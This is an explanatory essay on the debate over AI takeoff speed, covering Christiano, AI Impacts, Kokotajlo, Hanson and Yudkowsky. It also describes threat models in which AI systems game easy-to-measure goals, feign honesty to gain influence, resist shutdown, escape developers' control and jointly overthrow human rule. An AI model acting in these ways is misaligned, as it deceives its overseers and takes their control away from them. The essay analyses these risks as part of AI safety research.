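Whether a takeoff counts as slow also depends on how quickly AI's contribution grows. In a reply under *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considered a model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1, so the total had already roughly doubled over those four years, from 101 to 200, and the takeoff counts as slow.

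If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is 12.5. The total then goes from 112.5 to 225 with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff is fast. In this model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. Christiano had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30% when he proposed the definition, and in the same reply he raised it to between 40% and 50%. By 2026, world output had not doubled within either one year or four years.

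### Why a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner

Christiano remarked that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. The comparison holds fixed the date on which very powerful AI arrives. Suppose two forecasters both expect it in 2040. The one who expects a fast takeoff thinks that 2037 will be a fairly ordinary year, since weaker systems are not much use. The one who expects a slow takeoff thinks that weaker systems will change the world substantially before 2040, and that by 2037 they will already have pushed economic growth to 20% a year or more.

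The comparison works only if both forecasters agree about 2040, and they may not. But it helps clarify what Christiano meant by "slow". He expected the gap between AI that could produce 50% annual growth and AI that could produce 100% to last years, so ordinary institutions would not have the decades to adapt that the word suggests. Bostrom's categories would make this a "moderate" takeoff.

### Why AI might be an exception

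If most technologies improve gradually, anyone who expects a sudden jump in AI progress needs a reason to think AI is different. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews eleven such reasons, several of which Christiano answered. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.)

Paul Christiano thought the best argument for a sudden jump in AI progress was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar and they diverged recently in evolutionary terms, yet humans build cities and chimpanzees do not. AI might likewise go from nearly useless to extremely powerful after a small change in design. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI developers will make every system as useful as they can. An AI at the chimpanzee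 stage would therefore be much more useful than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts made the same reply and added that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

This reply explains why AI might not repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans. It doesn't show that an AI somewhat below human level would be valuable, which Christiano's argument depends on. AI Impacts called the argument weak but said further research could make it compelling, for example by finding that evolution had indirectly selected apes for the abilities in which humans far exceed them.

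Christiano and AI Impacts both disputed the argument that intelligence might depend on a single undiscovered idea, and that the first program to use it would far surpass the rest. Christiano answered that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. AI Impacts pointed out that people have invented many simple things and that few of them caused a large jump. Anyone who expects a large jump from AI has to explain why intelligence would be simpler than those inventions, or why its simplicity would matter more.

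Self-improvement was central to Bostrom's case. Christiano thought that AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it, and would speed up research by a smaller amount. AI Impacts noted that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though the difference might not matter to people living through it. Feedback loops are common, but very few grow fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else. AI Impacts said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion. It did not have evidence of this kind, such as the estimates of returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues cited in 2026.

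Another argument for a sudden jump was that software is easy to copy, so once developers had one human-level AI, they could soon run a huge number of them. AI Impacts thought this argument rested on a confusion. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each of them it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger, but AI Impacts found it hard to see how copying could cause one.

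A related worry is that steady technical progress could cross a threshold where its effects change suddenly, as when gradually improving boats may one day be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an economic argument about guns. Suppose existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fired them at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to build the faster gun, and buyers would pay far more for it. Bullet speed would therefore jump without a similar jump in value for money. AI Impacts admitted that this argument was theoretical and had little evidence behind it. The argument also offers limited reassurance about safety, since an AI that could seize power would be dangerous however much it had cost.

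Human-level ability could be such a threshold. An AI slightly worse than its human competitors might earn nothing, while one slightly better took all their work. AI Impacts replied that AI would overtake people gradually, because people vary widely in skill and any given AI will be better than them at some tasks and worse at others.

AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing enough to put the chance of a large jump around AGI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a program that learned to play several board games at a superhuman level, was a jump, and said that it would expect more jumps around AGI if so. It added that many thinkers disagreed and that the question remained open.

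### How often technologies jump

That conclusion depends on large jumps being rare. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and measures its size in years. A 20-year discontinuity is an improvement that would have taken 20 years at the old rate. In 2007, for instance, the best chess programs improved by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress.

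Researchers had been collecting historical cases of technologies that might have improved abruptly since 2015. AI Impacts (2015) gives two purposes for the work: to learn whether AI progress would jump on the way to human-level ability, and whether AI would cause jumps elsewhere, such as in a single entity's share of the world's wealth. For each technology, the researchers gathered data, extrapolated the earlier trend and calculated how far the advance exceeded it. Choosing how to extrapolate took judgement. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it was worth at least 100. They also called a jump robust if they judged it to be a clear break from the trend.

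AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports 21 case studies covering 38 trends. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump worth ten or more years of progress, and 15 contained one worth at least a century. There were 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. These 88 jumps came from only 63 events, because one event can affect several measures. Ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), who counted 37 trends in her April summary, adds five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

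The transatlantic telegraph is one of the clearest examples of a sudden jump in progress. According to the collection *Historic trends in technological progress*, the first cable, in 1858, improved the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. The second cable, in 1866, added another 1,335 years' worth.

These figures are so high partly because earlier progress was so slow. An eightfold improvement counts as about 2,080 years of progress if the measure had been improving by 0.1% a year, but only three years if it had been doubling every year. The historical results are therefore hard to apply to a fast-moving field like AI. If performance doubles every year, an advance has to be about a thousandfold to count as a ten-year jump. A company that made five years of progress in a single training run would not reach AI Impacts'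 lowest category, yet it could be far ahead of every competitor.

AI Impacts chose cases that somebody thought looked discontinuous, then kept those that still looked promising after some research, so its 15 in 38, or 39%, is not an estimate of how many technologies in general make a large jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies and finds big discontinuities in 12. Assuming that a third of these would survive closer study, it estimates 4 in 50, or 8%, and suggests that even this may be too high. Large jumps would then be uncommon, but an 8% chance of an AI project making a century's worth of progress in one step would still justify some planning.

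Nuclear weapons matter most in this debate because they were both abrupt and important. Older explosives release energy from chemical reactions, while nuclear ones release the far greater energy that holds atomic nuclei together. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the jump to this difference. There is no energy source of intermediate strength that could have powered a bomb between the two, and AI Impacts saw no obvious equivalent in AI. Someone could still suspect that general intelligence will involve a similar jump, but would need a reason other than the example of the bomb.

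### Fast but continuous

Writers on AI risk had often treated a fast takeoff and a discontinuous one as the same thing. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (Martin, 2020) distinguished the two, because progress can follow existing trends exactly and still be fast.

A slow takeoff could still leave little time to prepare. Suppose that world output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Growth never jumps suddenly, and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition because the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. After seven years output has grown eightfold, and if the pattern continued, it would grow without limit before the end of the eighth year. Someone who waited for undeniable evidence before preparing might start in the seventh year and have less than two years left.

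Martin also suggested how a real discontinuity might happen. Some AI systems that try to design a better AI might find a few improvements and then stop, while others keep finding more. If small design changes turned the first kind of system into the second, progress would be discontinuous even if earlier systems had improved smoothly.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, divided the old picture differently, into the sudden emergence of human-level AI and an explosive aftermath in which AI rapidly goes far beyond that level. Either could happen without the other. If human-level AI emerges gradually and an explosion follows, researchers will have years to study weaker systems but little time to correct any remaining mistakes. A sudden emergence with no explosion would badly surprise them, but they could then study a human-level system for years. Christiano's argument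 that worse versions come first applies mainly to emergence, while the aftermath depends more on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What gradual progress meant for safety

In the older view, the danger came from a single *seed AI*, a first system that would improve itself until nobody could stop it. Its designers would have to get its goals right before switching it on, because they would have no comparable system to learn from and no second attempt. AI Impacts pointed out that planning for one decisive deployment, or for one party suddenly gaining a decisive advantage, arguably makes sense only if a large discontinuity is likely. Grace thought somebody could take over the world without a discontinuity, but that this was less likely.

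If progress is continuous, many developers would have powerful systems, rather than a single project. Some of these systems would be badly aligned, and harm could build up across the economy before any one system was strong enough to take control. Martin argued that people who worried about this had kept most of the assumptions behind the older arguments and only become less confident that takeoff would be discontinuous.

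If progress was gradual, as Christiano expected, researchers could also test safety methods on AI that was able to change the world but was not yet beyond human control. Researchers who expected a sudden jump had to work out in theory how a superintelligent AI would behave. Christiano thought a slow takeoff would make it obvious well before any catastrophe that AI was going to transform the world, and would give policy-makers time to respond. But he warned that all this would happen within a few years, in a world that was changing very quickly, and that people "could easily drop the ball" unless they prepared in advance.

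Christiano and AI Impacts mostly argued that a slow or continuous takeoff is likely. They gave much less support for their inference that it would be safer. Data on telegraph cables and explosives cannot show whether developers would find an AI's faults in time or whether governments would act on them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had addressed those questions directly in 2014, but with guesses rather than evidence.

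Christiano did not claim that a slow takeoff would be safer in every way. A reader objected that after a fast takeoff, a well-aligned AI would only have to stop people from building a dangerous one, while in a slow takeoff it would have to compete with badly aligned systems already deployed. Competing might force its developers to trade some safety for capability. Christiano agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier. He replied that some safety plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. He doubted that a plan that relied on either would do well in a messier real world.

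### The trouble with measuring takeoff by GDP

Even if takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, the extra years may come too late to help. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) objects to judging takeoff by gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output. He argued that safety depends instead on when we reach the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster. He thought AI could bring us to that point well before or well after economic growth accelerated, but probably before.

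A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition even if people lose their chance to respond before the four-year doubling of world output begins. Suppose that in 2032 an AI company has a system that can do most of its research and break into almost any computer network, and the system escapes the company's control. It has barely affected world output, because factories, hospitals and building sites have not yet adopted it. Output then doubles between 2033 and 2037, and again in 2038.

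Output can lag behind technology because firms need time to reorganise around a new tool. Economists have found that a technological advance may even reduce output at first. GDP also depends on the prices of many different goods. If AI made half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper and left the rest unchanged, the whole basket would cost 55% of what it did before. If AI made that half ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost about 50%. The second AI would be vastly more capable, but the price of the basket would be only slightly lower.

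The same objection applies to predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. Kokotajlo gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. He preferred this definition to waiting for the first year in which world output doubles, because it depends on what the software could do, even if people are slow to adopt it. But it still measures AI by its effect on growth, and an AI could be too weak to produce 30% annual growth but strong enough to defeat the people trying to control it.

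Christiano could accept all this and keep his main argument, since he claimed that weaker AI would transform military power and research as well as the economy. He would then need to measure takeoff differently, from the time AI systems are strong enough to reveal the problems that matter until the point of no return. This would be harder to track than GDP, which statisticians already publish, because there is no published measure of how close the world is to losing control of its AI systems.

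## 2019–2020: Doubts that a slow takeoff removes the danger

It is less obvious how people could lose control of AI if no system ever leaps far ahead of everyone else. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes how this could happen gradually, as people use AI throughout the economy. He thought this was more likely than the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In one version of this future, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want. In the other, some systems try to gain influence for themselves.

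Christiano was describing what would happen if researchers failed to align AI, and he expected them to do well enough to avoid catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he said he had made the number up.

### Getting what is easy to measure

Machine learning mostly works by trying many things and doing more of whatever succeeds, so it suits goals that someone can measure quickly. An AI could learn to win a man's vote by testing thousands of messages on people like him. Learning to help him decide whether a candidate would create the kind of society he wants would be much harder, because nobody can score the answer. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure.

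Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, of which residents report 800, and its police ask an AI system to reduce the number of reports. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and bring reports down to 720. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but if it deterred half the people who now report burglaries, reports would fall to 400, so the system recommends the form. If the police notice and switch to a survey of how safe residents feel, the system might still not reduce burglaries, because reassuring residents could be easier than protecting them.

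Christiano thought people could keep up for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst methods. But as AI systems took on more of the economy, their plans would become too complicated for people to check. People would then need other AI systems to check them, and would have to train those systems on measurable goals too. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while AI advisers merely convinced them that their money was having the effect they wanted.

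In Christiano's scenario, human reasoning has a little less influence each year, without any sudden jump in AI capability. He thought there might never be a moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Later writers called a similar process *gradual disempowerment*.

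The scenario casts doubt on the claim that researchers and institutions will notice problems and respond to them. They would normally notice problems through crime figures and surveys, but the AI systems learn to improve these measures.

In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already pursue what is easy to measure, and saw no clear reason why advanced AI would make this worse. Christiano replied that he was describing the methods developers actually use, and agreed that AI need not always have this weakness. Rohin Shah expected AI to improve human reasoning as well, which would help people keep up.

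Carl Shulman doubted that people could keep only partial control of AI for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. But another commenter pointed out that a slightly misaligned system might also pursue the wrong goal when asked to solve alignment. Shulman's hopeful case is therefore strongest if people can check the AI's solutions.

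### Systems that seek influence and fail together

In Christiano's other scenario, developers train systems by searching through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to get people to rely on it. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence.

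Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be common, because influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But developers improve successful systems a little at a time, so they might settle on good behaviour before any system was sophisticated enough to fake it.

In Christiano's scenario, the first failures would be isolated. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might resist when officials tried to shut it down. People would fix these problems, but Christiano warned that if they did this well, they might see no medium-sized failures before a very large one.

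During a slow takeoff, people would depend on AI more and more. Suppose AI systems run 10% of a country's essential services in one year, 20% the next and so on, and the country could cope with losing them all at once only while the share was below 60%. The systems may be only slightly more capable in the year the share reaches 60% than in the year before. But a system that seeks influence would then have a different incentive, because people could no longer recover from a general breakdown and take back control.

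Christiano called such a breakdown a *correlated automation failure*. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might set it off. A few systems would stop behaving as intended, the disruption would put others in situations unlike any in their training, and more would fail. It could also happen quietly, for example if generals gave an order and their automated army did not carry it out.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had hoped that with several AI systems in the world, a treacherous turn by one would be less likely to be decisive. In Christiano's scenario, having many systems does not help if they turn at the same time. The scenario also counts against the claim that weaker systems reveal the problems stronger ones will share, because the weaker systems behave well for as long as they have more to gain from doing so than from turning.

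Richard Ngo questioned why AI systems would all turn on humans at once. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. Every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, he said, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai offered China's Warlord Era as a counterexample, since many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without any strong agreement. Ngo thought that causing a catastrophe despite opposition would be difficult for systems as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

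When Ngo reread the post, he became less confident in the scenario because it was so vague. Christiano had not said what the failing systems would do, or whether they would need to control armies for the damage to be permanent.

### Whether smarter agents serve people worse

Hanson, who had argued in 2008 against a sudden takeoff, was also unpersuaded by the gradual version of the danger. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* treats this version as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to act for them, as an investor pays a fund manager, and the agent can take advantage of whatever the principal cannot see.

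Hanson expected these losses to self-serving agents to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work AI did. He knew of no research showing that smarter agents cause worse problems, other things equal. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet still predict only modest losses. As an example, he said that a twelve-year-old monarch would not obviously be worse off with cleverer advisers.

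Christiano replied that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He argued that people who can't follow their agent's reasoning are in much the same position as people whose agent hides information from them. He added that the young monarch's trouble starts when the neighbouring kingdom gets much cleverer advisers. To compete, the child has to hand over more and more decisions to advisers whose plans are too complex to understand. Christiano was disputing the claim that competition won't cause larger harms as time passes.

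Hanson answered that some models do pair a principal of limited ability with a perfectly rational agent, and that these do not predict huge extra losses. He asked for a concrete model that predicted them. Other critics pointed out that the standard models assume someone can enforce contracts. Hanson's evidence is therefore strongest for a world in which courts and police still work for people, and Christiano feared that they would stop doing so.

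### How long a slow failure would last

Shulman also complained that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking these scenarios involved no robot armies. The news site Vox had described the gradual scenario as one of human irrelevance. Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear and that the gradual half of his post was misleading about timing.

He expected AI capable of causing a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a period of extraordinarily fast progress. Once people could no longer steer society, machines might take over by force only about a year later. He had concentrated on the period before that because he thought it held the last chances to prevent disaster.

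In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained that if people delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they could not simply change their minds later. Those systems would be far more powerful than people and could stop any attempt to reverse the change. This is a reason to doubt that people will respond effectively before it is too late. For example, an eight-year takeoff might leave people only five years to act, and they might not know when that time had run out.

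Christiano still thought that faster progress would make both problems worse, and that in a very fast takeoff the same failures would happen inside a single AI lab. But he was scared even if people had several years.

### Kokotajlo's case that a slow takeoff could have one winner

Christiano's scenarios involve many AI systems across the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought a single project might still be able to take over. In August 2019, Kokotajlo, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He then argued as follows:

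1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could sometimes have conquered the rest of the world. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months covers as much ground as 30 years used to.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so an AI project could have one when takeoff begins.
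4. By keeping its discoveries secret, the project could hold on to its lead for a few years.
5. One project could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress never jumped.

Suppose the leading company is one year ahead of its nearest rival, and then everyone's progress becomes ten times as fast. If the company is still one year ahead, its lead is now worth ten years of progress at the earlier speed. To match the 30 years in Kokotajlo's comparison, it would need a three-year lead.

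No country managed this during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo believed that England had tried to keep its new machines from spreading abroad, but that spies and entrepreneurs had smuggled the designs out. He thought one company could guard its secrets better than a whole economy, especially for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. An AI company could also survive without selling its best technology, as DeepMind had for years on its parent company's money. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

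Critics disputed the argument's history and economics. One argued that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in the world of 1910. Christiano doubted that a company could afford to keep its discoveries to itself, since competitors that sold theirs would have more money for research. But he agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

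### The mistake in the argument

Within a few months, Kokotajlo himself noticed what he came to see as the main error, which none of these critics had found. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead.

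He compared two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, and at their new speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds.

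For example, suppose two companies each gain 100 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. If neither company can use anyone else's ideas and the leader stays a year ahead, its lead will grow to 1,000 ideas.

Suppose instead that both companies gain 900 ideas a year from public research. The leader adds 100 secret ideas of its own and its rival adds 90. After a year the leader is 110 ideas ahead. The rival gains 990 ideas a year, so it needs only about 40 days to gain 110.

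| Situation | Lead in ideas | Lead in time | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the acceleration | 100 | 1 year | 1 |
| After it, with all ideas secret | 1,000 | 1 year | 10 |
| After it, with most ideas public | 110 | about 40 days | 1.1 |

If most ideas are public, the lead gives barely more of an advantage than it did before takeoff. The result therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work. In 2014, Grace had raised a similar point against Bostrom's lag argument.

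Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. When a commenter suggested that the central claim survived, he replied that the correction led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to keep a decisive lead.

He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive if a project could maintain it, and that leads of this length were common. He also thought success might help a leader stay ahead by attracting talented staff, investors, and users whose data would improve its systems. If one corporation did 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought this would probably give it a decisive advantage.

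Kokotajlo also thought critics were picturing the wrong kind of takeover. He thought a corporation might use advanced technology to gain control of the United States government through lobbying and activism, rather than by fighting it. By then, AI systems would probably have already taken over the corporation.

In what remains of his argument, Kokotajlo disputes the claim that a response will work in time, because rivals and regulators cannot correct a project that has become strong enough to ignore them. By the time he wrote the review, however, he was more worried about points of no return in general. He thought the most plausible disaster was a version of Christiano's correlated failure, in which powerful AI systems joined together to overthrow human rule.

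### Small steps without a clear place to stop

The 2020 forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares the safety of slow and fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, people could experiment on weaker systems, and outsiders would be more likely to notice that a project was becoming dangerous and would have time to impose controls. Concern could also grow, perhaps after an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, until people took for granted that AI, like nuclear power, needed extensive safety measures. In a fast takeoff, the outcome might depend entirely on one small team.

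But a fast takeoff might have the advantage of a clear threshold. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Others later feared that a particle collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might cause a global catastrophe. In each case, somebody had to decide whether to go ahead before a definite moment. Scientists investigated, found no serious danger and continued.

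The post compares a slow takeoff to climate change, where harm builds up from many small contributions. If a company makes its AI 10% more capable every year, anyone who wants to stop this year's version has to explain why it is dangerous when last year's nearly identical version did no harm. After ten years the AI is about 2.6 times as capable, though nobody ever decided whether to make an increase that large. This is an argument against the claim that researchers and institutions will notice problems and respond, because there may never be an obvious time to do so.

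The physics cases give this argument limited support. Both investigations were reassuring, so they show that people will look into a danger, but not that people would stop if the danger proved real. The post acknowledges that it is unclear what would have happened if the answers had been less definite. The report on the atomic bomb said only that a runaway reaction was not "likely". Physicists also had a well-tested theory for calculating the danger, and AI developers have nothing comparable for a new system.

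A fast takeoff might not have a visible threshold either. If one missing idea separates a weak AI from an extremely powerful one, as Bostrom thought possible, the developer who finds it may mistake it for a routine improvement. According to the post, people will halt a dangerous project only if they know which project it is and can make an understandable case that the risk is real.

Climate change is evidence for both sides. Governments have been slow to act on it, partly because fossil fuels are useful now and much of the harm comes later, and the same could be true of AI. But gradual warming has also given scientists decades to measure it and engineers decades to develop alternatives. A commenter offered a more hopeful example, human cloning, which people decided not to pursue, largely for ethical reasons, without waiting for a disaster. A slow takeoff may therefore give people the chance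 to stop if they are willing to set a limit themselves.

The post argues that the benefit of weaker systems depends on how people react to them. People might be wary of AI, as a careful chess player is when a much stronger opponent appears to blunder. If they instead trust AI as they trust a calculator, years of access to weaker systems will teach them little about its dangers. Society also needs institutions that can act on what researchers find, and the post describes humanity's record at controlling dangerous technologies as mixed. Yudkowsky later cited the COVID-19 pandemic in support of this doubt.

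A slow takeoff could also bring new dangers, because it would probably involve more AI projects. An AI that respected human independence might not stop another company from building a dangerous system, and people might be tempted to tinker with the goals of a system that already worked well. These risks challenge the claim that the added time won't bring larger harms. The post replies that well-behaved systems would at least exist by then, and might defend people against a dangerous one or bargain with it on their behalf.

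The post still favours a slow takeoff, on the grounds that it probably makes the technical problem easier. But it advises against mostly neglecting slow takeoffs in favour of work on fast ones, because the benefits of a slow takeoff depend so much on competent institutions or luck. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had advised safety researchers to prepare mainly for fast takeoffs.

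## 2021: Yudkowsky, Christiano and others dispute takeoff speed

In 2021 Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky to respond to *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 essay in which Christiano said he expected weaker AI to transform the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit he had helped to found in 2000. On 14 September he read through the essay, typing his objections as he went, and then argued about it with Christiano in an online chat.

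Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later, and Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed it in early November. MIRI (2021) published the first of these transcripts on 22 November. They are part of a series of conversations that also included Ngo, Carl Shulman and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. Soares argued the next year that AI's capabilities would advance faster than its alignment. The series ended with a discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky.

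Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires world output to double over four years first, and Yudkowsky thought it obvious that this would not happen. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, attract enormous investment and speed up research for years before it outgrew human control. But he was less certain than Yudkowsky, and in 2018 had put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%.

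### Most of the technology, little of the impact

Christiano's argument depended on the claim that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would exist, at least in some sense, but argued that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now had 10% of Amazon's market value. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas, and handled a tenth as many transactions.

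Technology gives a system abilities, and the system then has to use them to affect the world. Yudkowsky thought either step could be very uneven. An AI with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs might have far less than 95% of the final system's ability. A capable AI might also achieve little because of an obstacle it could not quite overcome, such as a law or a watchful operator.

Christiano replied that whatever the world-ending system could do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing more slowly. If one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argued, developers would have built another years earlier that could do it in a month, and that slower system would have reached overwhelming power first. He had no strong view about what share of the technology an earlier system would contain. He agreed that single projects often go from useless to working when someone finds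 a missing trick, but he expected this to be rare among the leading projects, which have already found the easy improvements.

They disagreed about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky thought it clearly broke the trend and used mostly existing techniques. Christiano measured the break in Elo, a rating that rises or falls with a player's results. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and by DeepMind's figures its later program AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano had first suggested five years ahead, but settled on about ten after allowing for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings.

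AI Impacts counts an advance as a discontinuity if it represents at least ten years' worth of progress, so AlphaZero roughly qualifies. Christiano thought the jump was possible because so few people had worked on Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find a smooth trend afterwards by choosing the right measure. But he admitted that in 2015 he could not have predicted that Go in particular would break its trend.

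### The first critical pile

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

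Suppose two nuclear piles each start with a million neutrons. The number of neutrons is multiplied by 0.999 each generation in the first pile and by 1.001 in the second. After 10,000 generations, the first has about 45 neutrons and the second has about 22 billion. The physics is continuous and the piles are almost identical, but the reaction shrinks in one and grows in the other. An AI might cross a similar threshold when each improvement it makes to itself leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or an hour.

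Christiano thought this left out the people who would be improving AI at the same time. He expected AI to take over that work once it could make progress about as fast as they could. If human researchers were doubling AI's output every year, the first doubling after AI took over might take six months and the second three months. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when a system that took a year to do so would already match them.

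Cotra tried to find the exact disagreement when Christiano and colleagues discussed this a week later. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours or in a couple of years. Christiano considered two hours impossible. They agreed that an AI able to make the transition in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but disagreed about how long before. Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need was halving every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the slower AI would arrive about 13 years earlier and finish the transition long before anybody built the faster one. Cotra understood Yudkowsky to think that AI could not make the transition at all until it crossed a threshold, and would then need very little time.

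As Enrico Fermi's team added layers to the Chicago pile, they measured the neutrons and predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. A sharp threshold can therefore be safe to approach if people have a good theory and something to measure. When Christiano suggested measuring AI progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a task falls, Yudkowsky said this would be interesting but not obviously relevant. If he was right, AI developers could be near a threshold without a measurement like Fermi's neutron counts that would let them predict it.

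### Chimpanzees, elephants and cheetahs

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano had already responded in his essay that engineers, unlike evolution, will try to make every system useful.

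Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for usefulness either. It selected them for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Natural selection adds genes slowly, he argued, so relatively few changes must have made many abilities possible at once. He agreed that engineers were taking a different route, since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a broad but shallow ability that no animal has. But he saw no reason to assume that this route would transform the economy before somebody found the deeper kind of general intelligence.

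Christiano also doubted that humans owed their success to a special new design. He thought the main difference between chimpanzees and humans was brain size, along with further changes of the kind already under way in other primates. Extrapolating from how intelligence varies with brain size among people, he put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, or at an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky considered this comparison plainly wrong, partly because people with an IQ of 40 often have damaged brains rather than small ones.

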